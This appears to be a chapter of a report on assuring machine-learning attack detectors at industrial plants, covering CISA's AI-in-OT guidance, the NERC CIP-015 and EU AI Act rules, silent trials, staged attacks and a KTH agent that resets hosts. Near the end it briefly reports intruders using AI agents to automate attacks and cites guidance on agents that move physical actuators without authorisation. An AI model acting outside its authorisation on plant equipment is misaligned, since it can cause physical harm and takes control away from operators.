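Assuring a detector means gathering evidence that it works well enough at a particular plant, both before anyone relies on it and while they do. Published scores can't provide this evidence, because results from a testbed or simulator often don't carry over to real plants. Official guidance describes most of the steps and some laws require a few of them, but operators must set most of the numbers themselves.

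### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA published its guidance on AI in OT on 3 December 2025, together with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in any role at a plant, so attack detectors are only one of its subjects. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI. Operators should know its risks, train their staff, and agree with vendors and integrators who is responsible for what.
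2. Consider whether AI suits the plant. Operators should check the business case, protect their data and question vendors about the AI in their products.
3. Establish governance and assurance. Operators should assign responsibility, test systems before use and include AI in their existing security work.
4. Build in oversight and fail-safes. People should stay involved in decisions, monitor the system and plan for its failure.

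Under the guidance, operators should know how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. The illustrative plant, with one attack a year and a 0.1% false-positive rate, would get about 105 false alerts for every 0.9 real ones. The guidance sets no acceptable ratio. In its fictional example, a company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead sets numerical goals for downtime and maintenance costs, but requires only that erroneous alarms be "rare" and come with context. A vendor and an operator could easily disagree about whether three false alerts a day are rare.

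The guidance treats operator overload as a safety risk, since wrong alarms distract people and can lead them into further mistakes or unnecessary downtime. It also warns that staff may come to depend on the AI, miss whatever it misses and forget how to run the equipment by hand. It recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or their own senses.

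To deal with drift, operators should log the system's inputs and outputs, track its performance and set limits for safe behaviour. The guidance also advises them to update models continuously with new plant data. This needs some care, because Shi and colleagues found that an update can make a detector worse.

The guidance holds people responsible for functional safety and advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. It states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Operators should also be able to bypass the AI, and should decide in advance how badly it has to perform before they return to conventional automation or manual control. For a detector that only raises alerts, this mostly means keeping the limit alarms independent of it and making its failures visible. A crashed detector raises no alerts,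 so without a separate warning, operators can't tell a crash from a period with no anomalies.

All of this guidance is voluntary. Darktrace, Fortinet and Nozomi Networks, which sell security products, contributed to it, but it still tells operators to consider established tools before choosing AI.

### Which rules require monitoring

Companies that run the US power grid have a specific legal duty to look for anomalies. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's *CIP-015-1* requires companies to collect data from their control networks, use at least one method to detect anomalous activity, and evaluate what they find. They must also protect the data from tampering and keep the data on each anomaly until they have dealt with it. The standard covers the control systems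 with the greatest potential impact on the grid, and medium-impact ones with outside network connections.

A company could comply with the standard while using a poor detector, because the standard sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on false alerts. Its examples of evidence of compliance are documents, such as the detector's settings, a description of normal traffic, and records of anomalies and the company's response.

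NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* (2025), a non-binding explanation, lists high rates of false positives before tuning as a known limitation. It lets companies choose between machine learning, signatures and other methods. It also describes suppressing alerts during work such as turbine maintenance as a sign of a mature system. Suppression saves effort, but an intruder could act during that time without raising an alert, and companies need not keep data that they have not linked to an anomaly. It would be safer to hide the alerts from the control room but keep recording the scores, and to end the suppression automatically when the maintenance permit expires.

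The standard covers network traffic. NERC says companies need not collect data from 4–20 mA circuits, which carry many sensor readings as an electric current. So a detector that reads process data from a historian database would probably not satisfy the standard by itself, even if it caught attacks that network monitoring missed.

The duty also hasn't started yet. On 10 August 2026, FERC approved a successor, CIP-015-2, which extends monitoring to systems that control electronic and physical access. According to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*, the first obligations begin on 1 October 2028, for high-impact systems and for medium-impact systems at control centres, and the last begin on 1 October 2031.

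Four other frameworks often come up when operators buy a detector: the IEC 62443 series of international standards for ICS security, the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, NIST's guide to OT security, and the EU AI Act.

| Framework | Status | Monitoring | Accuracy of a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-015 | Binding on covered US grid companies from October 2028 | Requires anomaly detection on control networks | No figure |
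| IEC 62443 | Voluntary unless a contract or regulator adopts it | Includes continuous security monitoring | No figure |
| NIST's guide to OT security | Guidance | Recommends monitoring | No figure |
| NIS2 | Binding through national laws | Requires risk management and incident handling | No figure |
| EU AI Act | Binding, in stages | Does not require a plant to install a detector | Requires "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems |

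The AI Act comes closest to regulating accuracy, but it may not apply to attack detectors. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must state the accuracy of these systems in the instructions for use. According to the Act's recitals, however, a component intended solely for cybersecurity is not a safety component.

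The distinction between cybersecurity and safety products is hard to apply to anomaly detectors, because they respond to both attacks and faults. A vendor that sells an autoencoder only to warn of intrusions has a good argument that the product is not high-risk. The argument is weaker if the same product also warns of dangerous equipment faults or can stop a pump. Operators should ask about a cybersecurity product's legal status before using it for safety.

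The EU has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament adopted the amendments in June 2026. They give standalone high-risk systems another 16 months, until 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight stay the same. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

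### The steps and the evidence for them

An operator can divide assurance into six steps. The last column shows whether there is a record of anyone taking each step or only advice to take it.

| Step | Evidence it produces | Documented or advised |
|---|---|---|
| Set the purpose and alert budget | Written targets that the detector can fail | Advised, without figures |
| Collect data from all operating modes | A record of how often each mode occurs in the data | Advised; documented in part at a research facility |
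| Run the detector without authority | False alerts per week at this plant | Advised |
| Stage test attacks | Detection rate and delay for each type of attack | Advised; documented at the SWaT testbed |
| Decide who answers an alert | Procedures, and a record of each investigation | Practitioners describe responding to alarms; required in part for covered grid networks from 2028 |
| Monitor, retrain and requalify | Performance over time, and test results for each new version | Advised; practitioners describe revising their alarm rules |

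The practitioners in the table are the 18 people Fung and colleagues interviewed. They mostly described conventional tools, and their accounts show that some plants do this work, but not how many. The research facility in the table is Blakely's sodium loop, whose records contained no start-up or shutdown.

### Setting targets and collecting data

A useful statement of purpose names the attacks, the equipment and the response, because a goal like "detect cyberattacks" is too vague to test. An operator could instead write "detect a falsified level reading in the supply tanks in time to send someone there". If a tank takes 40 minutes to overflow and the drive takes 25, the detector must raise an alert within 15 minutes.

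The operator should set the alert budget before seeing the vendor's results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them. In line with the advice to consider established tools, the operator could also test PCA and a few better limit alarms against the same budget.

The purchase contract is the operator's best chance to secure information it will need later. CISA recommends contracts that require vendors to explain the AI in their products, restrict how vendors use plant data, and let the operator switch AI features off. Vendors should also report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. It would also make sense for an operator buying a detector to ask for notice before each model update and for access to the raw anomaly scores, which it needs to test a different threshold.

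Before training, the operator should list the plant's operating modes and count how many times each one occurs in the data, rather than the hours it lasts. A six-hour cold start recorded once a second provides 21,600 readings but only one example of a cold start. If a backup pump has never run, staff could run it during data collection. If that is impractical, they can record the mode as untested and expect false alerts when it occurs.

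CISA notes that the knowledge of the people who run the plant is needed to capture rare cases relevant to safety. They also know which unusual days were due to maintenance, and this helps keep mislabelled periods and possible attacks out of the training data. The data also need protection because voltages, pressures and flow rates can reveal how a site works, and a model trained on them may retain that information.

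### Running silently beside existing alarms

CISA recommends testing AI first on infrastructure built for testing, then on realistic equipment outside production, including physical hardware, and only then in the plant. It prefers designs that push data out of the operational technology network to ones that give the AI system lasting access into it. A detector on trial can work this way, receiving a copy of the process data without being able to change anything and sending its alerts to an engineer instead of the control room.

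The engineer has to investigate every alert and record its cause. Otherwise the trial only counts alerts and doesn't show which are false. It is also worth recording whether a limit alarm went off or an operator noticed the event before the detector did, because a detector that is usually later adds little.

The length of the trial depends on the budget. Suppose the operator accepts one false alert a week and wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. If false alerts come independently and at a constant rate, the trial has to last this long:

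| False alerts during the trial | Weeks needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 10.5 |

A detector that raises one false alert every three weeks would typically produce two in a six-week trial and come close to passing. One that raises exactly its budget of one a week would rarely pass, however long the trial lasted. A detector's false-alert rate therefore has to be well below the budget for the operator to show that it meets it.

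The rate of false alerts can vary with the season and the plant's operating mode. Three weeks with few false alerts in summer provide little evidence about winter, and a trial that includes no filter wash cannot show how the detector will behave during one. The trial should therefore continue until each important operating mode has occurred several times, even if the detector has already met its weekly target for false alerts.

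### Staging test attacks

A silent trial measures false alerts, but it measures detection only if someone attacks the plant during the trial. Staging an attack on live equipment could damage it, so operators can instead alter the copy of the data that goes to the detector, for example by freezing a level reading or replaying yesterday's flows. This is safe, but the plant's controllers never receive the false values and so don't react to them. Tests on spare controllers or a testbed can include that reaction.

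Testing a detector on only a few staged attacks provides weak evidence of its reliability. If it catches all ten of ten attacks, its true detection rate for attacks of that kind could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. To show a rate above 90%, it would have to catch 29 out of 29. Catching variations of one attack also doesn't show that the detector would catch other types, so the tests should include slow changes, replays and interference with valves as well as sudden jumps.

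Someone other than the vendor should choose the attacks used to test a detector. Water Defense, the rule-based detector at SWaT, did much worse against outside teams than in its designers' own tests. CISA recommends regular red teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system as an attacker would.

A few tests should include the control room. The operator could send a test alert without telling the shift, then record how long people take to respond and whether they check the right equipment. But one person on duty has to know it is a drill, so that nobody stops the plant.

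### Answering alerts and controlling changes

Before the detector goes live, the operator has to decide who receives an alert at night, what they check, whom they call and what they may do without permission. After each investigation, staff should briefly record the cause, the action taken and the time it took. After a few months, the operator can use these records to calculate the cost per false alert for the cost model.

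CISA advises operators to define performance indicators and review them regularly with vendors and staff. For a detector, the most useful are the number of false alerts per week, the share of alerts investigated, and the time each investigation took. Operators can set a count of false alerts that triggers a review. A detector that just meets a target of one false alert a week would produce nine or more in four weeks only about 2% of the time, so that count is a good reason to look for drift. If the cause is serious, operators can return the detector to silent running and keep the limit alarms on.

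Retraining produces an untested detector, so the operator should keep the old version and run both on the same saved period of normal operation and the same staged attacks. If the new version raises fewer false alerts but misses attacks that the old one caught, retraining may have taught it to treat those attacks as normal. The new version can then run in a short silent trial before it takes over. New equipment, firmware or set-points are also reasons to repeat the tests, even if the model has not changed.

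Audits of US grid companies suggest that reviews do not always keep up with such changes. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* describes a 2026 FERC staff report that found capabilities, including in AI tools, that existing reviews had not assessed. The consultancy reads this as a warning about change control. The finding concerns AI tools in general, but a detector could also change in this way, for example if a vendor's update allowed a passive monitor to block traffic and the product no longer matched the one the plant had approved.

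### Why a person usually stands between an alert and a shutdown

Although an automatic system could respond to an attack within seconds, most guidance puts a person between the alert and the response, because an alert rarely establishes the cause and a wrong response can itself do harm. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. The US grid standard does not require companies to block anything, and NERC notes that many monitoring products are deliberately passive to make them very unlikely to disturb operations.

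The argument for automating the response is speed, which matters more as attackers get faster. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents in which intruders used AI agents to automate parts of an attack, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations. The agency advises organisations to name people who may carry out containment actions approved and tested beforehand, and does not call for automatic shutdowns. Those people can then act without waiting for permission, but the decision stays with a person. The advice covers computer networks in general, so a plant would also have to check how each action affects the physical process.

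The earlier cost model shows when it is worth waiting for a person to investigate an alert. Suppose again that an unneeded shutdown costs $50,000, that one attack happens each year, and that a timely response avoids a loss of $1 million. An automatic system stops the plant at every alert. A person investigates first and never stops the plant for a false alert, but some of the damage happens during the investigation.

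| False-positive rate | Yearly cost of automatic shutdowns for false alerts | Most that waiting could cost | Automation is cheaper if waiting forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5.3 million | $900,000 | Never cheaper |
| 0.01% | $525,000 | $700,000 | More than 75% of the avoidable loss |
| 0.001% | $52,500 | $500,000 | More than about 11% of the avoidable loss |

At the 0.1% setting, having a person investigate is better than automation, even if every attack does all its damage during the investigation. Automation makes sense only when the false-positive rate is very low and the process fails quickly. If attacks came once every 20 years, automation would not be worthwhile at any of these settings.

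The result changes if the automatic response is a cheaper action, such as only cutting remote access. If each unneeded cut cost $1,000, false alerts at the 0.1% setting would cost $105,000 a year. Automation would then be cheaper than waiting if waiting failed to prevent more than about 12% of the avoidable loss. Plants should therefore consider automating cheap, reversible actions long before they consider automating shutdowns. Such actions have limits, though. Cutting remote access at Muleshoe would have locked the intruders out, but the booster pump would have kept running on the set-point they had changed.

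### An agent that may restart a process

Researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden trained an agent that decides for itself when to intervene, as Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*. They built a software replica of an industrial network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks, and attacked it repeatedly over 14 days of running time.

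Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six packet counts from different parts of the network. It estimates how far an intruder has got and chooses one of seven actions. It can do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset every host in the supervisory and control networks. A reset reboots the target, renews its credentials and changes its network address, which should remove the intruder's access. A reset can also briefly interrupt the process.

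The best of three versions of the agent keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them at each interval. It performed almost as well as a comparison agent that could see the network's true state, which suggests that a few traffic counts can contain enough information to choose a response. However, the agent updates its guesses with a model that includes how the attacker behaves. A plant operator has no such model of a real intruder, and the guesses could be wrong if the intruder behaved differently.

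The training data were also limited. The researchers collected 40,000 intervals but estimated that a full model of the traffic would need about 100 million, which would take 95 years to record at the same pace. They instead used a simpler model that depends only on the attacker's current action. They did not study whether this model works for other networks or kinds of attack.

A plant would first need to know how often the agent resets equipment when no one is attacking. Even one unneeded reset per 10,000 decisions would cause an interruption every three or four days. The physical effect also matters, because restarting a tank's controls while the tank is filling is different from restarting a software copy of it. The researchers leave operational safety to future work and plan to test their approach on an industrial testbed.

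US agencies have begun to write guidance on AI agents that act outside their instructions. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with the NSA and CISA, is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Its examples of incidents include agents that manipulate physical actuators without authorisation, so it could become relevant to plants that let such agents control equipment.

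A plant can already use part of the KTH design without letting software restart anything. For each machine, the agent tracks the probability that an intruder has scanned it or taken it over, and Pogorelec points out that a console could display this probability without the trained agent. An operator who saw the probability rise for one controller could send someone to the tank and prepare to switch to manual control before deciding whether to reset anything.
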